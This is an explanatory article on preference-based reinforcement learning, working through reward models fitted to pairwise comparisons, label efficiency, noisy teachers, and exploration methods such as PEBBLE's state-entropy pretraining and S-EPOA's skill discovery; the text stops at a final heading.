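# Label efficiency and exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning without a behavioral prior

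## How an agent learns from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a simulated robot, on tasks for which nobody has a satisfactory formula for success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gives the agent a numerical reward after every move, and the agent adjusts its behavior by trial and error until the rewards are high. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher, often a person, instead watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one. A neural network fitted to many such choices then supplies the agent's rewards.

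The main expense in learning from comparisons is the teacher's time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that hired raters took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and a run needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons. Researchers therefore study how well an agent can perform with a fixed number of answers, its label budget, and call a method label-efficient if it performs well with few. Label efficiency depends heavily on exploration, the agent's search for behavior it has not yet tried, because a teacher can only compare what the agent has already done.

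The idea of learning from comparisons comes from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrated a behavior, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used the rankings to build its next attempt. *APRIL* (2012), by the same researchers, improved the choice of what to demonstrate. Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, shortened the demonstrations to pairs of snippets that begin in the same state. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, using clips of one to two seconds that can begin in any state.

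### A walking robot

Walker is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forward or backward but not sideways. It belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used Walker to test *PEBBLE*, an algorithm that much later work builds on, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still uses it for testing.

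At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes the robot's situation. For Walker the state is 24 numbers, which *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) breaks down into body orientations, torso height and joint velocities. The agent then chooses an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In PEBBLE, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

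The reward is a number attached to each step. In the walking task it combines an upright torso with forward speed, as *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, and *dm_control* (2020), the paper on the suite's software, fixes its range at 0 to 1 per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a score for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1,000. For training, algorithms use a slightly different total, the return, in which later rewards count for less:

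return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The agent aims to learn a policy with the highest expected return. PEBBLE uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward.

A person had to write that reward, and even in this small environment it does not capture everything we want from the behavior. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues report that a Walker trained on the suite's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Another Walker learned to walk on both legs after 200 comparisons from a human trainer.

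### The feedback loop

Suppose the agent never receives the true reward. Training begins with a randomly initialized policy, which controls the robot for a while. The method then cuts segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions, from the recorded movement. In PEBBLE's Walker experiments, a segment is 50 steps long and contains 1,200 state values and 300 torques. A human teacher sees it as a video of about one second.

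A query is a pair of segments shown to the teacher, and a label is the teacher's answer. For a similar two-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues gave raters written instructions to prefer the segment in which the robot's center moves to the right or, if the two are about equal, the one in which the center is higher. Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". For segments A and B, the label is (1, 0) if the rater prefers A, (0, 1) if the rater prefers B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The method discards pairs marked "can't tell".

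The labels train the reward model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. Training adjusts the network so that its numbers, summed over each segment, agree with the teacher's choices. The policy then trains on these numbers by ordinary reinforcement learning, as if they were the true reward. As its behavior changes, it produces new segments for the teacher to compare. On PEBBLE's Walker task, the teacher labels a new batch of comparisons every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. In the 2017 design, policy training, labeling and reward-model training run at the same time. On robot tasks, a quarter of that design's comparisons come from the untrained policy at the start, and the rate of comparisons then falls, reaching half its initial value after two million frames.

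Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, and the results were poor. The early segments covered only the states that the early policy visited, so a reward model fitted to them captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, for instance, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, which led to very long rallies.

The same authors found that people gave consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, although a score from one to ten would carry more information. On the control tasks, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, even when a program supplied exact scores. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) point out in their review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, that a teacher who compares two single actions has to know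 their long-term consequences, whereas anyone can watch a segment of behavior and judge how it went. However, a preference between segments doesn't show which moments led to it.

### One label, worked through

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A. The model assumes that the teacher prefers A to B with probability

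P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap R(A) − R(B) and follows a logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives over 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

To fit the reward model, the method minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the teacher in fact answered. For a label (y(A), y(B)) it is

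loss = −y(A)·log P(A ≻ B) − y(B)·log P(B ≻ A)

with natural logarithms, added up over all labels so far.

Suppose Walker shuffles forward without falling in segment A, and falls and lies on the ground in segment B. The reward model is still poor and gives A an average of 0.02 per step and B an average of 0.04, so over 50 steps R(A) is 1 and R(B) is 2. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or 0.27. The teacher prefers A, so the label is (1, 0) and the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training then raises R(A) and lowers R(B), in proportion to the model's error of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If after some updates R(A) is 2.5 and R(B) is 0.5, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the teacher had called it a tie, the loss would have been lowest with the two sums equal.

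Because R(A) is a sum, the push of 0.73 applies equally to all 50 steps of the segment, including the good stride and the stumble after it. The network can learn to score the two differently only from other comparisons, in which the stride occurs without the stumble. Each answer of "A" or "B" also provides at most one bit of information, while the network has many thousands of weights.

The labels also don't determine the reward's baseline, because adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the gap between segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on it. They also correct for human error. The original formula treats a wrong answer on an obvious pair as nearly impossible, so a single mistake where the summed rewards differ by 10 would add 10 to the loss. They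 instead assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from one answer at about 3.

A single reward model does not show where its predictions are uncertain. The usual remedy is an ensemble of several reward models trained on the same labels. Christiano and colleagues (2017) and PEBBLE both use three. Christiano and colleagues train each model on its own random resample of the labels and average the models' normalized outputs. The models tend to agree on pairs where the labels provide enough information to predict the winner. If they put the probability that A wins at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for one pair, and at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for another, the labels have provided little information about the second pair. The spread in these predictions, called ensemble disagreement, serves as a rough measure of uncertainty.

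### Old experience and a moving reward

An on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from experience collected with its current policy, so it has to collect fresh data whenever the policy changes. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, name this as one cause of the very large amounts of practice that such algorithms need. Their own algorithm is off-policy, which means it can also learn from what earlier policies did. It stores the state, action, next state and reward from every step in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from that buffer. One network, the critic, learns to estimate the return that follows from an action in a given state, and the policy shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. A bonus for randomness in the policy keeps it trying different actions.

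When the reward is learned, the rewards stored in the replay buffer can become outdated. Suppose the buffer holds a reward of 0.6 for a step from early in training, and the reward model, after more labels, now gives −0.2 for the same state and action. The critic would go on learning from the 0.6. Christiano and colleagues preferred on-policy algorithms because these cope better with a reward that changes during training. PEBBLE keeps the replay buffer and recomputes the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, which is called relabeling. The PEBBLE paper argues that the choice of algorithm affects the number of labels needed as well as computing time, because an algorithm that uses experience poorly also uses feedback poorly.

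Off-policy reinforcement learning differs from offline reinforcement learning, which usually means training on a fixed set of recorded data without collecting more. Abdelkareem and colleagues classify soft actor-critic as "offline", but in PEBBLE the robot keeps moving and adding new data to the buffer.

### The ideal scripted teacher

Few laboratories can afford people for every experiment, so most published label counts come from a scripted teacher, a program that compares segments using the task's true reward, which is hidden from the agent. An ideal scripted teacher adds up the true reward over each segment and always picks the one with the larger total. It answers immediately, and the experimenter can also use the true reward to measure how well the trained agent performs.

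The ideal teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher true total reward, is also more accurate than any person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, simulates teachers of varying rationality by multiplying the true totals in the Bradley-Terry formula by a constant β. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows without limit the teacher becomes ideal. Between segments with true totals of 30 and 29, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, while the ideal teacher always does. *B-Pref* calls evaluation on the ideal teacher alone unrealistic, and the algorithms it tested often did badly once a teacher could give wrong answers. Real people did better than this might suggest, though. On the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient,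 and on a four-legged robot they were more efficient, apparently because the raters were instructed to favor an upright posture. Still, a label count from an ideal teacher is best taken as an optimistic estimate of how many labels a person would have to supply.

### What the agent can do before the first label

Policies differ enormously in their behavioral prior, which is what they can already do before any preference feedback. A Walker policy with random weights has almost none. Its torques have no relation to balance or walking, so the first clips show a robot that falls and twitches. Lee and colleagues observe in PEBBLE that such a policy neither reaches a good range of states nor behaves coherently, and that a human teacher will likely find its clips hard to judge.

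A pretrained language model is at the other extreme, because it has already learned from a very large body of text to write plausibly before anyone compares two of its answers. If asked twice to summarize a news article, it will usually produce two readable summaries, perhaps one more accurate than the other, so the teacher's label concerns the quality the teacher cares about. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on such a model uses the same kind of reward model and the same loss, with whole responses in place of segments, and commonly adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. These labels select among abilities the model already has, while Walker's labels have to guide it toward an ability that no clip has yet shown.

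## Why comparing random behavior teaches little

An untrained Walker can easily produce clips, but a teacher's answers about them provide little information about walking. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from unreliable labels, describes this as a general problem. Queries drawn from a random initial policy tend to be uninformative, so even early progress requires many queries.

A query comparing two clips of random behavior can fail for three reasons. The clips may be almost equally bad, so a teacher who sometimes errs will answer almost at random. Both clips may lack the states that matter for the task, so even an accurate answer cannot concern those states. Or the motion may be too incoherent for a person to judge. These failures often occur together, but they need to be distinguished because published label counts usually come from an ideal scripted teacher, which is affected only by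 missing states.

### Clips that are almost equally bad

A Walker that falls at the start of an episode and cannot get up spends the rest of its 1,000 steps on the ground. The standard versions of some of their robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls, but Christiano and colleagues removed that rule because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task that no teacher had supplied. Many early queries can then compare two fallen robots.

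A teacher who wants to see walking has no reason to prefer a robot kicking on its back to one folding over its knees, even though the two clips look different. In *DAPPER*, a method for teaching four-legged robots to walk, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) similarly write that people struggle to choose when both clips are similarly undesirable or equally good, even if they can see how the movements differ.

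Information theory offers a way to measure what an answer to such a query is worth. The entropy of an answer measures how unpredictable it is. If the teacher will pick clip A with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper on robots that choose their own questions, builds the value of a question from two such entropies:

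information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the true reward)

The average covers all the rewards that are still possible given the labels so far, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the robot knew the true reward. Subtracting it leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the goal, which is the only part the robot can learn from. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same quantity, usually called the mutual information between the answer and the reward's parameters. It measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the reward on average.

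In the limiting case, a query compares a trajectory with itself and gives no information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes. The answer has the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit, but it would have the same uncertainty if the reward were fully known, so the information gain is zero. A comparison between two fallen robots is close to this case.

### A gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3

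Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, both equally likely. Clip A's total reward is higher than clip B's by some gap under one function and lower by the same gap under the other. The teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the agent tries to identify the true reward function.

Before the teacher answers, "A" and "B" each have probability 0.5 regardless of the gap, so the first term is always 1 bit. The second term depends on the gap. If the gap is 0.1, the teacher picks the better clip with probability 0.525, the answer has an entropy of 0.9982 bits, and the label provides the difference, about 0.0018 bits of information. If the gap is 3, the teacher picks the better clip with probability 0.953, the entropy falls to 0.28 bits, and the label provides 0.72 bits.

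| Gap in total reward | Noisy teacher picks the better clip | Information, noisy teacher | Information, noise-free teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0018 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.044 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 bits | 1 bit |

An answer of "A" at a gap of 0.1 raises the probability the agent assigns to the reward that favors A from 50% to 52.5%. At a gap of 3, the same answer raises it to 95.3%. For small gaps, an answer gives about 0.18 times the square of the gap in bits of information. The agent would need at least 400 answers at a gap of 0.1 to learn as much as it would from one answer at a gap of 3.

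Gaps of these sizes are not unusual on Walker. Over a segment of 50 steps, a gap of 0.1 is an average difference of 0.002 per step, and a gap of 3 is an average difference of 0.06. Two robots on the ground could easily differ by no more than 0.002 per step, while a robot that shuffles forward and one that has fallen should differ by much more than 0.06.

With a noise-free teacher the second term vanishes, because the reward fully determines which clip has the higher total and the teacher always picks that one. The label then provides the maximum of one bit whether the gap is 0.1 or 3. A noisy teacher's label would provide almost no information on near-equal clips, and experiments with the ideal scripted teacher hide this problem completely. The noisy teachers of *B-Pref* expose it, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still bases its noisy labels on their design, with a rule that discards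 a query when neither clip is informative.

Even an ideal teacher gives the label (1, 0) whether A is better by 0.1 or by 3. If the reward model already had the correct totals for a pair with a gap of 0.1, its predicted probability would be 0.525 and the usual loss would be 0.64, so training would push the totals further apart. The learned reward therefore tends to exaggerate small differences, such as those between one fallen robot and another. This is consistent with a result in *B-Pref*, where a scripted teacher that called near-equal pairs a tie, or skipped pairs in which both clips had low totals, trained better agents on a four-legged robot than an ideal teacher that always picked a winner.

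### How unsure people are about close pairs

The value of 0.0018 bits depends on the assumed noise. For a teacher whose rationality constant β is 30, a gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 3 does at the β of 1 assumed above. How much information is lost by comparing nearly equal clips therefore depends on how finely people discriminate, which we cannot determine from the arithmetic alone.

Kadokawa and colleagues measured this with five volunteers. They trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot to hold 25 combinations of body height and tilt, then showed the volunteers pairs of videos below a reference video of the target posture. Each volunteer answered the same 105 queries by choosing the left video, the right video or "can't decide". On the closest pairs, they chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they did pick a video, they were right more than 80% of the time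 at every level of difficulty. Every volunteer could decide on every pair that differed by more than 0.4 on the researchers' scale, which compares how far each robot is from the target.

Suppose two equally likely rewards rank a pair of clips in opposite orders, and "can't decide" gives no information about which clip is better. With an answer 40% of the time and 80% accuracy, the information formula gives an expected 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.11 bits. An ideal teacher provides about nine times as much, and a coin flip would provide none. Every policy in the videos had finished training and the robots moved coherently, so the hesitation came from how close the clips were, not from confusing motion.

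Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) did the labeling themselves for *S-EPOA*, a method that looks for pairs people can tell apart. They compared 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips for each size of gap in true return, and their answers matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. They knew the tasks well, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the goal. They also wrote a scripted teacher that answers at random when the returns of two episodes differ by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average return. This threshold is therefore smallest for the weakest agents. At a fraction of 0.1, an agent that averages 20 points out of 1,000 receives reliable answers about episodes 2 points apart, while an agent that averages 800 needs a difference of 80. The rule may well understate how hard the earliest queries are to answer.

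The formula also explains why methods that pick their own queries can choose uninformative ones. In every row of the table above, the answer is equally unpredictable beforehand, at 1 bit, so a rule that selects only for unpredictable answers cannot distinguish a pair that yields 0.0018 bits from one that yields 0.72. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes an older selection rule that could ask people to choose between two equally good or equally bad options, and replaces it with one that weighs what a correct answer would teach against the person's ability to give it.

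### Clips without the states that matter

Now suppose the teacher never errs and the task is like a combination lock, with ten steps, two possible actions at each step, and only one sequence that opens it. The teacher prefers an attempt that opens the lock to one that does not, and otherwise calls a tie.

An agent that acts at random chooses the correct sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that exactly one of two attempts succeeds is

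2 × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) ≈ 1/512

In nearly all the other pairs, both attempts fail and the teacher can only call a tie. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 26 to 43 minutes on average to reach the first pair with exactly one success. With twenty steps instead of ten, only one pair in about 524,000 would have exactly one success, and the average wait would be two and a half to four weeks of nonstop comparisons.

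A policy that chooses the right action 90% of the time at each step opens the ten-step lock in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its attempts. If the same teacher compares pairs of these attempts, exactly one attempt succeeds in 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%, of pairs. The teacher's answer therefore concerns the goal in almost half of the queries, compared with one in 512 before. A policy that is right only 70% of the time per step still produces about one such pair in 18.

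In the lock example, the behavioral prior changes only the attempts. The teacher, the loss and the label stay the same, yet the number of useful pairs rises by a factor of more than 230. Useful pairs are most common when a policy succeeds about half the time. If the policy is right 99% of the time per step, both attempts usually succeed and the share of pairs with exactly one success drops back to 17%. More generally, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) predicts that each further answer will provide less information as the reward becomes better known.

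Even an agent with access to the true reward would have to try about a thousand random sequences before it opened the lock, so the number of attempts is an ordinary exploration problem. But a simulated attempt takes a fraction of a second of computing time, whereas an attempt shown in a query takes a person's attention. Christiano and colleagues describe interaction with the environment as often radically cheaper than interaction with people. An agent that shows its random attempts to a teacher uses up labels on exploration.

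Longer segments make more comparisons informative when the important event is rare but does not depend on a long chain of correct actions. Suppose a rewarded event, such as a hit on an enemy ship, occurs at 1% of time steps. If the teacher compares single steps, exactly one of the two contains a hit in 2% of pairs. With segments of 25 steps, the length Christiano and colleagues used for video games, this rises to 35% if hits are independent. They observed that with sparse rewards two clips often both score zero, but that such ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips instead of single states. Longer clips would not help on the lock, since a clip can already show an entire failed attempt.

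### An experiment with the noise turned down

Near-equal clips and missing states both make a query less useful, so a method that helps could be fixing either problem. Kadokawa and colleagues partly separated these effects in a comparison. Their scripted teacher gives no preference when the difference between two clips falls below a threshold, which they varied from zero to well above the human range. At zero, the teacher can rank every pair, so near-equal clips don't make queries less useful.

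The baseline shows the teacher pairs of clips from a single policy, which it updates step by step as labels come in. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares clips from different policies. With the threshold at zero, the baseline needed slightly more queries than DAPPER, and the difference widened as the threshold rose. At the strictest human-like setting, DAPPER reached the target posture within 2,000 queries, but methods that took their clips from a single policy did not. At thresholds higher than those the volunteers showed, DAPPER failed too.

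Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the disadvantage that remains at zero to "policy bias". Each version of the baseline's policy continues the last one, so its behavior stays close to what the teacher has already seen. This is a milder form of missing states that persists after the random start. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because DAPPER also rewards its policies for producing clips that people can tell apart and uses computing time to train each policy from scratch. Still, the results suggest that narrow behavior hurts learning even when the teacher can rank everything, and that the harm grows quickly once the teacher has a person's limits.

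### Motion that a person cannot judge

A scripted teacher reads the true reward from the simulator, so it can label any behavior. A person has to recognize a movement before judging it, and PEBBLE warns that the random torques of an untrained policy may not produce a recognizable movement.

In their instructions for a task in which a cart balances a pendulum, Christiano and colleagues told raters to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. A tie still yields a label, but a "can't tell" takes up the rater's time without yielding one.

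Raters may also state a preference when they should decline to answer. If they see no attempt at walking, they may prefer the robot that twitches less or lies further to the right. This is worse than choosing at random, because random errors cancel out over many labels, while the reward model would learn a consistent preference for calm robots as part of the task.

It is plausible that people cannot judge random motion, but there is little direct evidence for it. The clearest hint comes from the video game Qbert, where the agent of Christiano and colleagues never learned to beat the first level from human labels. They suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. They also found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the rating time grew in proportion to length. These observations concern clips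 that show too little context, whatever the agent's skill. The volunteers in DAPPER watched robots that had already learned to walk, so their answers don't show how well people judge random motion. There is more support for the difficulty of comparing close pairs, which comes from two small studies.

### What early labels can still teach

The lock is an extreme case of a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. Only complete success earns anything. Missing states matter much less under a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress at every step. For example, a teacher can prefer the Walker that drags itself forward a little faster, and that preference guides learning toward walking even though neither clip shows a stride.

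If every correct action in the lock earned one point, whether or not the other nine were correct, two random attempts would have different totals in about 82% of pairs, compared with 0.2% under the original sparse reward. If every sequence is equally likely to be the correct one, a noise-free answer about two random attempts gives about 1.3 bits of information under this dense reward and 0.02 bits under the sparse one. The dense figure can exceed one bit because "tie" is a third possible answer. Identifying one sequence among 1,024 takes ten bits, so a handful of good answers could in principle suffice under the dense reward, while the sparse reward requires hundreds of pairs.

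Most evidence on label efficiency comes from tasks with dense rewards, which are the favorable case. B-Pref includes only dense rewards, explaining that sparse ones bring additional problems such as exploration. With a dense reward and an ideal teacher, an agent that starts from random behavior avoids both the shortage of relevant states and the noise on close pairs. With a noisy teacher, part of the difficulty returns, because the dense reward guarantees that two fallen Walkers receive different rewards but not that those rewards differ by more than 0.002 per step.

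Human teachers can sometimes give denser feedback than a game's score does. In the racing game Enduro, an agent earns points by passing other cars, which seldom happens in random play. Christiano and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm therefore has difficulty learning the game from its true score, and that training on labels from a scripted teacher that follows the score has the same problem. Their human raters tended to prefer any progress toward passing a car, and agents trained on the human labels outperformed the standard algorithm. A person can rank clips with equal scores by how promising they look, which a scripted teacher with a sparse reward cannot do.

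Early labels can also help keep an agent from pursuing arbitrary behavior. A reward model with random weights gives high rewards to such behavior, and a policy that trains on it will learn to pursue it. In their video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons from the untrained policy and fitted the reward model to them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that it would irreversibly learn a bad policy. On the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Agents can evidently succeed on dense tasks after a random start. But the experiments don't show how much those 175 labels contributed, because Christiano and colleagues tested no variant without them.

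Ties are also informative. A tie between two clips makes every reward function that would rank them far apart less likely, and Christiano and colleagues found that ties gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common. In B-Pref, the selection rules that led to the most ties on the four-legged robot also produced the best agents. Lee and colleagues expect uncertain queries to give the reward model more information, even when the answer is a tie.

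Under a sparse reward, the number of ways to fail limits how much an agent can learn from ties and bad clips. On the original ten-step lock, 100 ties rule out at most 200 of the 1,024 sequences, leaving at least 824 that are equally likely to be correct.

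## Exploring before the first question

Before asking the teacher for any labels, an agent can practice alone, using only computing time, until it has more varied behavior to show. Researchers call this stage unsupervised pretraining. It should give the agent a modest behavioral prior, and it mainly addresses the shortage of clips that contain relevant states.

In PEBBLE this stage lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten Walker episodes. The agent has no reward model yet, so PEBBLE computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience. This reward is high in states far from those the agent has already visited. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on it, and every step goes into the replay buffer, which supplies the teacher's first queries. After training a reward model on the first labels, PEBBLE replaces the intrinsic rewards in the buffer with learned ones, so the early experience still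 helps the agent learn the task.

### From state entropy to a distance

PEBBLE's intrinsic reward approximates state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visited states are spread. If p(s) is the probability density of visits at state s, then

H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

The entropy of the state distribution p(s) is low when the agent keeps returning to a few states and high when its visits spread out. For a robot, p(s) is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it from the buffer. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) explains the usual approach, which uses the distance from each data point to its k-th nearest neighbor. This distance is small where the density is high, because many other points are close by, and large where the density is low.

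Take a buffer of N states, each with q numbers. Around a state s, draw the smallest ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbor, and call the radius R. The ball contains about k of the N states, so it should hold about k/N of the total probability. Its volume is c·R^q, where c depends only on q. Probability divided by volume gives the density:

p(s) ≈ k / (N·c·R^q)

*Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this estimate to statistical work from 1965. Taking the negative logarithm gives

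−log p(s) ≈ q·log R + log(N·c/k)

The average of this quantity over the buffer estimates the entropy, apart from a small correction that depends only on k. The second term is the same for every state in a given buffer, and q only changes the scale. The agent can therefore raise the entropy by raising the average of log R, and PEBBLE uses that logarithm as the reward:

r(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbor)

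Lee and colleagues measure the distance against every state in the replay buffer. They also divide the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps its scale steady during training.

### A buffer of four states

Suppose a state is a single number, the buffer holds the states 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, and k is 1, so only the nearest neighbor counts.

| State | Distance to nearest neighbor | Reward |
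|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.03 |

The negative rewards do no harm, because in episodes of fixed length only differences between rewards affect what the agent learns. The agent earns 3.33 more at state 3 than in the cluster near 0, so the policy shifts toward actions that lead to state 3.

State 3 loses its advantage as the agent exploits it. If the agent next visits 3.1, which is 0.1 from its nearest neighbor, it earns −2.30. Recomputed with the new buffer, the reward of state 3 also drops to −2.30. A visit to 6 would have earned log 3, or 1.10, and a visit to 1.6 log 1.4, or 0.34. The reward thus favors the edge of the visited region, and then large gaps within it.

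The choice of k sets how quickly the reward for a region falls as the agent visits it. With k = 2, the reward for state 3 starts at 1.06 and is still 1.03 after the visit to 3.1, because the second-nearest neighbor of state 3 is 0.2. The agent has to visit the region again before the reward drops much.

### What pretraining added

To measure the effect of pretraining separately from the rest of PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues added it to Preference PPO, their on-policy version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. They report that it improved performance on the Quadruped and Walker tasks but claim no improvement on Cheetah, their third locomotion task, in which a two-legged robot has to run. Preference PPO received up to 2,100 labels, compared with at most 1,400 for PEBBLE.

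An on-policy learner cannot reuse the pretraining data to train its policy, so the improvement must have come from better first queries, a better starting policy, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these. PEBBLE can also train on the stored data, so Lee and colleagues expect it to benefit more, and pretraining did improve PEBBLE on Quadruped. All these tests used an ideal scripted teacher, so they don't show whether pretraining makes early clips easier for a person to judge, which is one of the purposes Lee and colleagues give for it.

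Later papers provide less evidence about pretraining than their number suggests. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues pretrained every method, including the agents that trained on the true reward, so the comparison is fair but doesn't show what pretraining contributes. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) pretrained a simulated drone with PEBBLE's novelty reward before teaching it acrobatic maneuvers. Their Walker experiments add three other components one at a time, so the gains there don't measure the effect of pretraining either. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives from several teachers, also starts with this pretraining because random initialization leads to uninformative queries.

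Practicing without feedback can also damage a physical robot, for example through repeated falls. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which takes its preferences from a vision-language model, warns that its state-entropy warm-up involves undesirable exploratory behavior because the agent has not yet received any feedback. The method keeps the warm-up because its experiments run in simulation and would otherwise start with a nearly empty buffer.

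### Skills that differ from one another

High state entropy does not guarantee that two clips differ in a way a teacher can judge. A single policy can reach many states by wandering through all of them in every episode, so any two clips may show the same kind of wandering. Mu and colleagues argue in the S-EPOA paper that state-entropy pretraining often has this result because its policies learn to explore without learning distinct behaviors.

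Skill discovery is an alternative form of pretraining. The policy receives an extra input z, called a skill, and learns to behave differently for different values of z. The objective is the mutual information between states and skills:

I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s | z)

The first term is the state entropy over all skills together, and the second is the average state entropy within one skill. The objective is high when the skills jointly cover many states and each skill covers only its own part of them.

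Suppose an agent has four skills in an environment with four rooms. If every skill spends equal time in every room, H(s) and H(s | z) are both 2 bits, so the mutual information is zero. If each skill goes to its own room and stays there, H(s) is still 2 bits, but H(s | z) is zero, so the mutual information is 2 bits. State-entropy pretraining would score the two cases equally, but a teacher comparing clips from two skills would see a difference between the skills only in the second case.

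To turn the objective into a reward, a network q estimates how likely a state is under a given skill, and the agent receives

r = log q(s | z) − log p(s)

The first part rewards the agent for going where its current skill usually goes, and the second is the novelty reward from before. In the four-room example, a skill that stays in its own room receives log 1 + log 4, or 1.39, at every step, while a wandering skill receives log ¼ + log 4, or zero.

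### S-EPOA

S-EPOA uses skill discovery in two phases. In the first, it trains a skill-conditioned policy with the existing method APS, in which a skill is a vector of ten numbers. APS rewards a state when its learned features point in the same direction as the skill vector, and adds a nearest-neighbor novelty term. Mu and colleagues multiply the novelty term by 5 to encourage exploration. This phase takes 500,000 steps on Cheetah and Walker and a million on Quadruped.

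In the second phase, the teacher starts to answer queries, and S-EPOA chooses pairs that a fallible teacher can probably tell apart. Mu and colleagues show why the usual rule, which picks the pairs with the highest ensemble disagreement, tends to choose pairs that are hard to tell apart. Suppose each reward model estimates the gap between two clips with an error of about 1 in either direction. If the true gap is 0, the predicted probabilities range from about 0.27 to 0.73. If the true gap is 4, they range only from about 0.95 to 0.99. The logistic curve is steepest where the gap is 0, so the same error produces the most disagreement there. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for every clip, which may not hold for real reward models.

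S-EPOA therefore trains a second network that predicts the total learned reward of each skill, and scores a pair of clips by

score = (1 + difference between the two skills' predicted rewards) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take a pair with a disagreement of 1 whose skills differ by 0.1, and another with a disagreement of 0.5 whose skills differ by 0.9. The ordinary rule picks the first pair. S-EPOA gives it 1.1 × 2, or 2.2, and gives the second 1.9 × 1.5, or 2.85, so the teacher sees the second. The same network picks the policy's starting point for the task. S-EPOA samples 50 skills and continues training from the one with the highest predicted reward.

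### How much S-EPOA gained

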